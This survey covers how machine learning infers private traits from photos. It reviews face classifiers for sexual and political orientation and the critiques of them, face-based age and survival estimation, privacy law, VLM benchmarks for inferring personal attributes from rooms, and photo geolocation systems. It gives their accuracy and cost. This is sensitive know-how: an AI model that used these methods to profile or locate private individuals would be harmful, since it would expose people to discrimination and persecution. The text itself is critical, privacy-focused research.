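In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, an online note last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang present the study as a warning. They write that companies and governments already run face recognition on millions of people, and that the numbers it computes can also be used to infer sexual orientation. They report similar accuracy on Facebook profile pictures.

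### Political orientation, with and without self-presentation

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied nearly the same method to 1,085,795 people in the US, Canada and the UK. Most came from a dating site and the rest from Facebook. The classifier told liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs on the US dating site and 73% on Facebook. People get about 55% of such pairs right, and a 100-question personality test was 66% accurate for the Facebook users.

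Some of this accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people in the US are more often conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points. On its own, the angle of the head predicted politics in 58% of pairs and facial expression in 57%, while glasses and facial hair were almost useless. Together these cues reached 59%, so the classifier was also using other information.

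The task was easier than judging a random person's politics because Kosinski left out users who had called themselves centrists, chosen another label or said they didn't know. These were about half of the dating site's users.

People had also chosen these pictures themselves. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) describes a stricter test. The researchers photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and the same head position, and controlled for self-presentation. With the influence of age, gender and ethnicity removed, the correlation between predictions and people's scores on a political scale was 0.22 for the algorithm and 0.21 for human raters.

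A correlation of r = 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences between people (0.22²). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of random pairs that the algorithm puts in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 57%

This isn't directly comparable with the 72% from 2021, which excluded people in the political middle. Still, the drop suggests that profile pictures reveal politics largely through choices such as pose and grooming. In *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, Kosinski told PsyPost that much of the signal in such pictures probably comes from self-presentation. In the laboratory, the algorithm also no longer did better than people, although it had far fewer faces to learn from.

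Some signal remained, however. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, and the model trained on the laboratory pictures also weakly predicted the political orientation of 3,401 politicians, with a correlation of about 0.13. A stable facial difference need not be inborn, since weight and diet can also change the lower face.

### Face shape or grooming

Wang and Kosinski believed their classifier had found differences in the face itself. In their data, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked this to a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. As evidence, they trained a second classifier on only the positions of facial features. With five pictures per person, it was right for 85% of pairs of men and 70% of pairs of women.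 The outline of the face alone, which people can't easily change, gave 75% and 63%.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the camera angle can change the apparent shape of a face. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. They suspected that straight men tend to hold the phone below the face and straight women tend to hold it above, which would produce the differences that Wang and Kosinski had measured.

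To check the role of grooming, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. This difference disappeared among men in their forties, which fits an explanation based on fashion better than one based on hormones. Straight men also had more tanned faces and were more likely to work outdoors.

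The researchers then tried to predict orientation from the survey answers alone. For pairs of women, they reached 63% accuracy using only the answer about eyeshadow, and 70% using seven answers about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work. Wang and Kosinski's classifier had reached 71%. Grooming could therefore explain the classifier's result for women, although this doesn't prove that the classifier used it.

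Other researchers tested that more directly by removing information from the pictures. Leuner collected 20,910 dating photos from several countries and blurred each face into a grid of 5 by 5 coloured squares, so that no nose or jaw was recognisable. The table gives the share of pairs each method got right with one picture per person.

| Information used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, whole face | 81% | 71% |
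| Leuner, whole face | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, positions of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, seven survey answers | – | 70% |

The coloured squares predicted orientation as well as the positions of the features did. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked the face until only a thin border of background was left. Both the border and three numbers for the average brightness of red, green and blue predicted orientation better than chance. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. Jaw shape and hormones don't affect the background, so at least part of the signal comes from how people take and choose pictures.

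Three of Leuner's other tests point the other way, though weakly:

- **Facial hair and glasses.** With equal shares of bearded men in both groups, accuracy for men stayed at 67%, and the same happened with glasses. These two cues alone therefore don't explain the result.
- **Camera angle.** The angle of the head had only a weak link to orientation. But Leuner had already removed pictures with strongly raised, lowered or turned heads, which limits what this test could find.
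- **Changed appearance.** Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves in a stereotypically gay and a stereotypically straight style. Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label. There were only six pictures, with similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes.

A more basic weakness in Leuner's data is that all the straight people came from one general dating site, while over 90% of the downloaded pictures of gay people came from two sites for gay men or gay women only. Leuner mentions that sites may compress pictures differently. If so, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the website.

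The original data are also in dispute. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, passes on an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had posted online. It found AUCs below 0.57 after the data were reshuffled and the selection of pictures was repeated. Gelman did not check this work, and a mistake that mismatched faces and labels could produce a similar drop. Wang and Kosinski had also altered the posted files to protect the people in them, though they expected this to change the results only slightly.

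Studies of human judges have not settled the question either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite one in which people identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% when friends had posted the pictures. They also cite research in which judges did no better than chance once the pictures were well controlled. However, *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people judged orientation from faces better than chance.

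Self-presentation probably explains most of what classifiers infer about orientation from profile pictures, though facial structure may also contribute a little. None of the classifier tests above used photographs of gay and straight people taken under identical conditions, as the 2024 study of politics did for its participants.

Kosinski argues that the cause matters little for privacy, because people can't control every cue in every picture. This holds for people whose pictures resemble the training data. But everyone in these dating samples had stated their orientation on a profile. People who hide theirs may also avoid the styles that the classifier associates with it, so the published accuracy may not apply to the people whom exposure could harm most. It also may not apply to passport photos, which leave little room for self-presentation.

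### What a score means for one person

Suppose a test correctly flags 80% of people who have a trait and correctly clears 80% of those who don't. The trait has a base rate of 5%, so 50 out of 1,000 people have it.

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

The test flags 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged person has the trait is

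(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

So if the woman from the baking forum posts a selfie and the test flags her, she is still much more likely not to have the trait. The test is right about 800 of the 1,000 people, whereas someone who assumed that nobody had the trait would be right about 950.

An AUC of 0.8 is usually a weaker claim than being right for 80% of each group. It means that when exactly one of two people has the trait, the system picks the right person 80% of the time, but a stranger's photo doesn't come in such a pair. AUC also doesn't depend on a threshold, though somebody has to choose one before the system can flag anyone. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.8 allows a threshold that is right for about 72% of each group. In the example above, that would flag 36 people correctly and 262 wrongly. Under the same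 assumption, a test that is right for 80% of each group would have an AUC of about 0.88.

Kosinski and Wang accept that calling everyone straight would be right more often than their classifier. They reply that a classifier is useful for ranking people, and give an example with 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, and an AUC of 0.91:

| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 |
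| Top 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 |

A random group of 100 would contain seven gay men, so the ranking raises the proportion almost sevenfold. The example depends on the accuracy that the study reached with five pictures per man, and Leuner's single-picture AUC of 0.68 for men would give a much less accurate list. The reply is still correct within that limit, because a classifier that is too unreliable to establish a fact about one person can still produce a list of suspects for somebody who doesn't mind being wrong about half of them.

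Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to measuring orientation outside its social context. According to Leuner, they also criticise the division of people into gay and straight and propose a third answer for uncertain cases. Abstaining in this way would reduce the number of wrong labels but leave the top of the ranking unchanged.

### Illness and ageing

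Some facial signs of health conditions have a known biological cause. Genes guide how the skull and the face's soft tissue grow, so a genetic syndrome can produce a recognisable pattern. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of chromosome 21, often have upward-slanting eyes and a flat nasal bridge. Doctors have long used such patterns for diagnosis.

In 2019, Yaron Gurovich and colleagues at the company FDNA presented DeepGestalt, a network trained on more than 17,000 pictures of patients with over 200 syndromes. In a test with 502 pictures, the right syndrome was among its ten best guesses 91% of the time. Every picture showed a patient with a syndrome, so the network only had to identify which one. Finding people with a syndrome in ordinary photos would be much harder because most syndromes are rare. If one affects 1 in 10,000 people, a network with a false positive rate of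 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every ten people who have it.

Other signs are less specific. Software can measure a pulse from video of a face, and an age estimate may reflect general health. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025), in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, trained a network to estimate age from 56,304 pictures, many of them of actors, politicians and other public figures. They assumed these people were of average health for their age, so if the network overestimates a patient's age, the patient may have aged faster than average. For people aged 60 and over, the network's average error was 4.09 years.

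The researchers applied it to 6,196 cancer patients whose clinics had photographed them before treatment, and expressed the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.15 per decade means that, at any given time, patients whose faces look ten years older die at a 15% higher rate than otherwise comparable patients.

| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio per decade of face age |
|---|---|---|
| Various cancers without metastases, Netherlands | 4,906 | 1.15 |
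| Cancers of the chest, US | 573 | 1.15 |
| Metastatic cancer, palliative care, US | 717 | 1.12 |

These figures account for other factors, which in the Dutch group included age, sex and type of cancer. Before that adjustment, the Dutch ratio was 1.43, which means much of the raw link arose because older people look older. In the two American groups, face age predicted survival but actual age did not. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a 2026 study of early-stage lung cancer, found a larger ratio of 1.39 per decade (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.71).

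The cancer patients looked 4.79 years older than they were on average, but this gap alone is not a sign of cancer, because patients treated for benign or precancerous conditions also looked older than they were. Their median gap was 3.41 years, compared with 4.55 for the cancer patients. This difference of about one year is much smaller than the network's usual error for a single face. Part of the gap between apparent and actual age may come from comparing clinic photos with pictures of celebrities, who may have had cosmetic treatment or retouched photos.

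FaceAge was most useful alongside other medical information. Doctors who predicted from a photo alone whether palliative patients would live another six months reached an AUC of 0.61. They reached 0.74 with the patients' medical records and 0.80 with a risk score that combined FaceAge and clinical data. The score included much more than the face, so the improvement can't be attributed to FaceAge alone. These results also don't show how well FaceAge would work on a selfie with make-up and a beauty filter.

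### When the inference is wrong

A wrong inference can harm a person as much as a correct one if somebody acts on it. Leuner cites a 2017 report that at least eight countries punished homosexuality with death. A straight man whom software labels gay in such a country is also in danger, and no document can prove that he is straight. An investigation may also expose private facts unrelated to his sexual orientation.

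Todorov, one of Wang and Kosinski's critics, warned that merely discussing face reading could encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work. Leuner adds that people will be frightened if they simply believe a government can read faces this way. Physiognomy, the idea that faces reveal character, is ancient, and racists have often used it to justify discrimination.

Bontempi and colleagues warn that insurers could use survival estimates based on faces to decide whom to cover. A healthy applicant who looks old might then be offered worse terms or refused coverage, perhaps without learning why. Employers could similarly misjudge people by relying on the personality scores that newer systems derive from whole photo albums.

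### Law on inferred sensitive traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under an exception, such as explicit consent. For years it was unclear whether these rules also covered data that reveals these traits only through inference.

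In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required officials to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) explains that one official objected because his declaration named his spouse. A spouse's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, so the court ruled that publishing it counts as processing special category data, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*.

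The case involved no pictures, but its reasoning extends to them. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* summarises the ruling as covering any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait. Read literally, that could include the box of tablets in the kitchen picture and most wedding photos. A company more clearly needs an exception if it runs software on profile pictures to infer orientation or health.

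In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court said that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company therefore can't escape the rules by arguing that its classifier is often wrong. In 2024, the court ruled that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. However, the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a private person who runs a stranger's photo through a model at home.

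The AI Act goes further for some traits, banning systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban, like the Act's ban on scraping faces, has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2025. Selling Wang and Kosinski's classifier in the EU would almost certainly break the ban.

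Health is not on the list, so the ban does not cover FaceAge. The Act also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including some sorting by law enforcement. A model that infers someone's religion from a crucifix on the wall probably falls outside the ban too, because a crucifix is not biometric data. Dawei Wang's results make this distinction harder to apply, because a classifier that predicts orientation from the edge of a selfie may be using the wallpaper as much as the face.

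## Inferring facts about a person from rooms and objects, from 2017

A crucifix on the wall or a box of tablets on the counter can reveal someone's religion or illness even when nobody is in the picture. Before 2017, most researchers built separate detectors for single details such as number plates, or trained software to sort whole pictures into private and public. *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) instead presents one long list of the personal information that pictures can contain.

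### A list of private details

They compiled an initial list of 104 candidates from European and US data protection rules, social networks' bans on posting personal information, and pictures that people had shared online. They dropped some, such as iris scans, because suitable pictures were hard to find, and merged others that were nearly the same. The final list has 68 entries, including "safe" for pictures with nothing private in them. Their dataset, VISPR (Visual Privacy), contains 22,167 pictures, almost all from Flickr, with about five labels each.

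The definitions mostly refer to things an annotator can point to:

| Attribute | Present if the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Medical history | Medicine or a prescription |
| Marital status | An engagement ring, or a bride and groom |
| Occupation | A uniform typical of one job |
| Religion | A religious symbol, religious clothing or a religious place |
| Nationality | A passport, or a person with a country's flag |

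In the picture of the birthday cake, the tablets would count as medical history, whoever they belong to, but the candles would not count as a date of birth because the definition requires a written date.

The researchers took networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures and retrained them to score each attribute. The best one reached 47.45 out of 100 on mAP, the ranking measure used in the relationship studies. It did well on passports, tickets and hospital treatment, which tend to appear in typical surroundings. It confused student cards with driving licences and missed small details such as wedding rings. It also failed to recognise relationships or who owned a car. Orekondy and colleagues explained that such attributes require reasoning from several cues together.

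### Stated preferences and actual pictures

Orekondy and colleagues also wanted to know whether people notice private information in pictures. They first asked 305 online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much accidentally publishing each attribute would violate their privacy. The answers differed so much that the researchers sorted the workers into 30 profiles. Some workers were relaxed about most attributes but very sensitive about politics, religion or sexual orientation.

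In a second survey, 50 people looked at small groups of pictures, imagined that they were the person shown, and rated how uncomfortable they would be sharing them. Afterwards they stated their preferences for the same attributes in words. The two matched well for passports and credit cards. People were less worried by pictures of families and cars with readable number plates than their stated preferences implied. They were more cautious than their stated preferences about pictures showing a name or place of birth, perhaps because many of these were official documents.

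The researchers concluded that people often fail to follow their own preferences. But part of the gap may exist because the written questions were about an anonymous account that a leak might expose, while the pictures were supposed to appear on a photo-sharing site, where family photos are normal.

They also designed software to warn people before they share a picture. It computes a risk score:

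risk = max over all attributes a of (yₐ × uₐ)

Here yₐ is the estimated probability that the picture contains attribute a, and uₐ is how sensitive the user is about it. If the software is 80% sure that the picture contains medicine and the user rates medical history 5, the risk is at least 4. A network trained to predict the score directly was off by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.1 for people's own judgement of the pictures and 1.27 for the formula. But the formula was better than people at picking out the riskier pictures.

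The formula counts only the largest product, so it ignores what several weak cues reveal together. People sometimes take combinations into account. In *More than Meets the Eye*, 92 people judged computer-generated pictures of a café and an office with different sensitive objects in the background. When two background objects were unrelated, people based their judgement almost entirely on one of them. Some related objects caused more concern together than either did alone. A birthday cake and a church tower don't obviously belong together, so people may overlook what they reveal in combination.

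### From objects to conclusions

VISPR's labels mark that a picture contains medical information, but not which illness it points to. A VLM can also infer the illness. Just as GPT-4V linked the Packers logo to Wisconsin, a model can link an appliance to the countries where people buy it, or a form on a fridge to the authority that issues it, without anyone listing these cues beforehand. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reported on a specialised tool that helps police match an indoor photo to a particular Airbnb or Zillow property.

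### The first systematic test

Tömekçe and colleagues built a dataset called VIP (visual inference-privacy) to measure what VLMs can infer about the person who posted a picture. They took the pictures from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, and labelled them in three steps:

1. They chose forums that were likely to contain suitable pictures and drew pictures from them at random.
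2. They inferred whatever they could about the person from the picture alone. They could search online for as long as they liked, but recorded only answers that they considered reliable.
3. They read the person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that conflicted with them.

This produced 554 labels for eight attributes. Only 54 came from pictures that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. The researchers then asked seven VLMs about each labelled attribute, one at a time. GPT-4V did best, answering 77.6% correctly. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, reached 66.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini Pro at 60.8%, and the weakest model scored 53.3%. The refusals built into some of the models did not reliably prevent these inferences.

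| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of the picture | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

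GPT-4V correctly inferred 88.9% of the labels from pictures that showed part of a person and 76.4% of the labels from pictures that did not. More than half of the labels in the first group were for sex and age, which a hand or a reflection can make fairly obvious. The 76.4% figure matters more because it shows that staying out of a picture offers little protection when the room contains good cues.

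Gemini Pro scored low on inferring sex partly because it often answered that it could not tell anyone's sex from a picture without people. The test counted this answer as an error, though it is sensible for many photos of kitchens.

The researchers also rated how hard each label had been for them to infer. GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 85.1% on the easiest labels to 72.9% on those that needed the most reasoning but no online search. On labels that had required a search, GPT-4V was still about 80% accurate without searching, but almost all of those labels were locations, which were scored generously.

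### Zooming in and the cost of labelling

GPT-4V sometimes identified a detail as important but too small to read. In one illustrative example, it treated the appliances in a kitchen as evidence that the owner lived in the US and pointed out a document that might narrow down the location. An enlarged view showed that the document was a Colorado state tax filing.

Tömekçe and colleagues automated this for questions about location. The model first named three regions to enlarge. Software adjusted each region to cover 16% of the picture, cut it out, and sent the enlarged pieces back with a second request. A piece with the same proportions as the picture is 40% as wide and 40% as high, so its details appear 2.5 times as large in each direction.

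Zooming raised the share of precise answers from 58.4% to 64.9% for place of residence (five more of 77 labels) and from 34.8% to 39.1% for the place of the picture (four more of 92). When only the country had to be right, zooming made no difference for residence, presumably because larger cues already revealed the country. These numbers are too small to show how much zooming helps in general, but it worked without a human choosing where to look.

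The difference in cost was much larger. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, or $1,400 at $35 an hour, while GPT-4V answered all the questions in five minutes for $12. However, the researchers had to find out which attributes each picture revealed and check them against comments, whereas the model received 554 questions that people already knew had answers. GPT-4V would still have been much cheaper if it had been asked all eight questions about each of VIP's roughly 280 pictures, which would have taken about 2,240 requests and cost about $50.

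### How far the 77.6% can be trusted

The 77.6% applies only to facts that a person had already inferred. VIP has about two labels per picture, so the labellers found no reliable answer for roughly six of the eight attributes, and the models were not tested on those. On everyday videos, Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, gave no answer on income 99.42% of the time. A stranger would therefore probably learn far less from a random kitchen photo online than VIP suggests.

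Checking labels against comments made them more trustworthy, but it also made the test easier. Suppose 100 rooms look as if a woman lives there, and women live in 80 of them. The labellers write "woman" for all 100. If the comments always show the resident's sex, checking removes the 20 wrong labels, and a model that relies on the same stereotype scores 100% on the remaining 80 rooms. On all 100, it would score 80%. The test therefore leaves out many people who don't fit the stereotype. This probably helps explain GPT-4V's score of 94.5% for sex, since 108 of the 128 labels came from pictures without people.

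The check also works only for facts that people mention. Many Reddit users probably never state their income in 100 comments. The label is then only the researchers' guess, and a model that gives a different answer may be right. The low scores for income could therefore come from poor labels as well as from a lack of evidence in the pictures.

GPT-4V's 430 correct answers include some that named only the right country when the label gave a state or city. Requiring answers to be as precise as the labels removes 22 correct answers on residence and 41 on where the picture was taken, which lowers overall accuracy to 66.2%. Sex is also easy to guess, because a coin flip would get about half of the labels right. Under the stricter scoring, accuracy on the other seven attributes is 57.7%, even though most of the pictures show no one.

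Marital status was a similarly easy question, because the researchers only scored whether the person had a partner. GPT-4V got 18 of 26 right, but with so few labels, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 84%. Tömekçe and colleagues report a narrower range for the overall score, a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 81.1%, and repeated runs produced almost the same result. That interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not for any bias in how they chose pictures and labels.

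The researchers did not publish VIP, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't recheck its labels or run newer models on it. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a public alternative with 522 pictures and questions about the same number of attributes as VIP. It leaves out the true answers about the people concerned to avoid exposing them, so researchers can use it to measure how often a model answers a private question, but not how often the answer is right.

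### Which attributes models recognise reliably

In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) used the public VISPR dataset to test three small open VLMs from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The models had 4 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), few enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers gave each model the human annotators' definitions and asked, for each of 8,000 pictures, whether each of the 67 attributes other than "safe" was present.

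The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on pictures that have an attribute and its accuracy on pictures that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. For most attributes and models, the score was above 0.75, although the models had not been trained on VISPR. The answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL matched the human labels most closely.

The models rarely missed an attribute, but they often reported one that the annotators had not marked. This problem is worse for rare attributes, because almost all pictures lack them. The rarest attribute in the test appears in 12 of the 8,000 pictures. A model that correctly classified 90% of the pictures with that attribute and 90% of those without it would have a balanced accuracy of 0.9, but it would flag about 11 pictures correctly and 799 wrongly.

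Some of these apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. Each of the roughly 7,000 pictures had only one annotator, who chose from more than 100 attributes. To check the labels, Hrynenko and colleagues took the five attributes on which the three models agreed most, as measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement). For each attribute, they re-examined 50 pictures in which all three models reported it but the annotator had not.

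| Attribute | Agreement between models | Models right on re-examination | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.693 | 64% | Animals, drawings, statues |
| Gender | 0.680 | 18% | Statues, drawings, dolls |
| Hair colour | 0.650 | 22% | Drawings, statues, animals |
| Spectators | 0.641 | 70% | Groups who weren't watching anything |
| Partly visible face | 0.580 | 40% | Fully visible faces, animals |

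The models had found many ages and spectators that tired annotators had overlooked. For gender, the models agreed with each other almost as strongly but were usually wrong in the disputed pictures, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. The errors came partly from the instructions, which asked about "any subject in the image". A model could reasonably take that to include a statue, but the researchers counted only living people.

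All five attributes in the table concern people visible in the picture, and none requires inferring anything from a room. The test also required models only to detect whether an attribute was present, so a model could pass by recognizing medicine in a picture without identifying what it treats. These results support using small VLMs to find private details in large collections, but they can't confirm the accuracy that GPT-4V reached on VIP.

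### Newer tests of inference

Tömekçe and colleagues suggested that carefully made synthetic data could replace private photos in future tests. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models, including versions of Gemini and Grok, on synthetic social media data. Adding pictures to the text raised the average score for age from 7.19 to 43.99 out of 100. Gemini scored 78.39 for occupation and 99.82 for sex. Private facts may be easier to infer about synthetic people than about real ones, though, because software that generates a nurse's life will probably include things people associate with nurses.

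*PriMobiBench* (2026) reports that models are better at reading explicit personal data in phone screenshots than at inferring attributes from them, but that the gap is smaller for stronger models.

Mickens and six co-authors asked 465 American phone owners to rate inferences that language models made about them. Participants gave an app access to ten photos and to their contacts, calendar and current location. The models, including a 2024 vision-language model from Meta for the photos, then produced five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate.

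This test avoids VIP's main weakness, because the right answer doesn't depend on what a stranger could work out. But only 15.1% of the models' explanations mentioned photos, fewer than any of the other three sources, so the overall figure mainly reflects calendars, contacts and locations. The system also selected the inferences it expected to be both sensitive and accurate. Some were vague enough to fit many people, such as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Others were precise, including a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the name of the drug the person took for it.

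Some inferences that were wrong about the participant were true of someone close to them, as would happen if the tablets in the kitchen picture belonged to the woman's father. These inferences count as errors but can still reveal private facts about the other person.

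## Locating a picture from its contents, 2008 to 2026

Deleting the coordinates from a photo's file leaves visual clues to its location in the picture. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, could often use these clues to work out where Reddit users lived. By then, researchers had worked on geolocation for about fifteen years, mostly with systems built only for that task.

### Searching for similar pictures

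*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first modern attempt to locate photos from anywhere in the world. Its program described each photo by its colours, its textures and the number and direction of its lines. It then compared a new photo with over 6 million geotagged photos shared by Flickr users and returned the location of the most similar one, a method called nearest-neighbour search.

The program did not recognise objects, so it made mistakes that few people would make. The researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon (2008), reported that the program matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi. But it also placed 16% of more than 200 test photos within 200 km of their true locations, up to 30 times the rate expected from chance. Regions evidently look different enough that a photo's overall appearance helps to locate it.

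### Choosing a cell on the map

In *PlaNet* (2016), Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin treated geolocation as classification. They divided the Earth's surface into cells and trained a network to choose the cell that a photo came from. Because photos are unevenly distributed, they repeatedly split any cell containing more than 10,000 photos and dropped those with fewer than 50. This produced 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside. They trained the network on 91 million photos with coordinates in their metadata, which took two and a half months.

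PlaNet gives a probability for every cell, so it can express doubt. For a photo of a fjord, a simplified version split the probability between Norway and New Zealand. The finished network takes up only 377 megabytes. A nearest-neighbour search with the 100,000 numbers per photo that the latest version of Im2GPS used would need about 9 terabytes for the same 91 million photos. (The paper gives 8.5 gigabytes, apparently a slip.)

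PlaNet placed 3.6% of 2.3 million Flickr photos within 1 km of where they were taken and 28.4% within 750 km. Nobody had selected the photos for location cues, and many such photos show only a pet or a meal. A version that processed whole albums did about 50% better, because it could use a photo of the Eiffel Tower to help locate a photo of a croissant in the same album.

### Cells that follow borders

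PlaNet's cells had arbitrary edges, and its training treated a guess in the neighbouring cell as no better than one on another continent. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, changed both and added two more steps:

1. **Borders.** The cells follow administrative boundaries, because road markings and street signs often change there. Software splits crowded areas further, around clusters of photos.
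2. **Partial credit.** Training rewards the network for choosing a cell close to the right one.
3. **Captions.** The researchers continued CLIP's training with captions generated from map and climate data, for example about which side of the road people drive on. This taught the network to link such facts to how places look.
4. **Refinement.** After choosing the most likely cells, the system compares the photo's embedding with those of known places inside them and moves its guess to the best match.

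For the second step, let dᵢ be the distance in kilometres from the photo's true location to the centre of cell i, and d₀ the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The training target for cell i is

exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75)

The correct cell gets a target of 1. A neighbour whose centre is 30 km farther away gets 0.67, and a cell 300 km farther away gets 0.02.

PIGEON took panoramas of four Street View pictures as input and placed 40.4% of them within 25 km of their true location. It also won all six matches against one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View panorama. The researchers had trained it on this kind of picture, so the wins don't show how well it would locate a holiday snapshot. They trained a second version for ordinary photos, using over 4 million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia.

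*GeoSearch* (2026) lists scores on Im2GPS3k, a collection of about 3,000 Flickr photos that researchers have used since 2017:

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search, later version | 7.2% | 19.4% | 26.9% |
| PlaNet | 8.5% | 24.8% | 34.3% |
| PIGEON, version for ordinary photos | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a general VLM, placed 19.1% of the same collection within 1 km. The photos had been public for years, so some may have been in GPT-4.1's training data.

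### From a region to a street

A VLM writes its answer as a place name or coordinates instead of choosing from a list of map cells. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoTrace, a system built to show the steps a model takes to reach that answer. The model first lists the cues in the picture, with a confidence level for each, without naming a place. It then chooses a country, a state or province, a city, a neighbourhood and a street in turn, so that each answer limits the options for the next. It searches the web to check its guesses as it goes, and is supposed to stop at a coarser answer when the evidence doesn't support a more precise one.

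In one example, a photo shows two shop fronts and, faintly in the distance, the name of a third business. The buildings and road markings suggested that the photo was taken in the United States. All three businesses are chains, but few places have all of them near each other, and the model identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas. It also named an apartment building as the likely spot from which the photo was taken.

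The researchers tested GeoTrace on 525 outdoor pictures from around the world. They removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location, first with software and then by eye.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 25.71% | 16.95% |
| Within 25 km | 58.48% | 48.38% |
| Within 200 km | 78.86% | 66.86% |
| Median error | 9 km | 29 km |
| Mean error | 521 km | 1,321 km |

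A few guesses were wrong by thousands of kilometres, and someone with a single photo can't easily tell whether their guess is one of them.

Shi and colleagues report a cost of $0.173 per picture with Gemini-3-Flash, though their total of $95.38 for 525 pictures comes to about $0.18 each. At either rate, locating a thousand pictures would cost less than $200.

The step-by-step method mattered most for precise answers. When the researchers directly asked GPT-5-mini where each picture was taken, it placed 7.62% within 1 km of the true location, less than half of GeoTrace's share. Within 2,500 km, the two were almost equal, at 86.29% and 87.05%. Testing a model with only one plain question may therefore underestimate what a patient user could find out.

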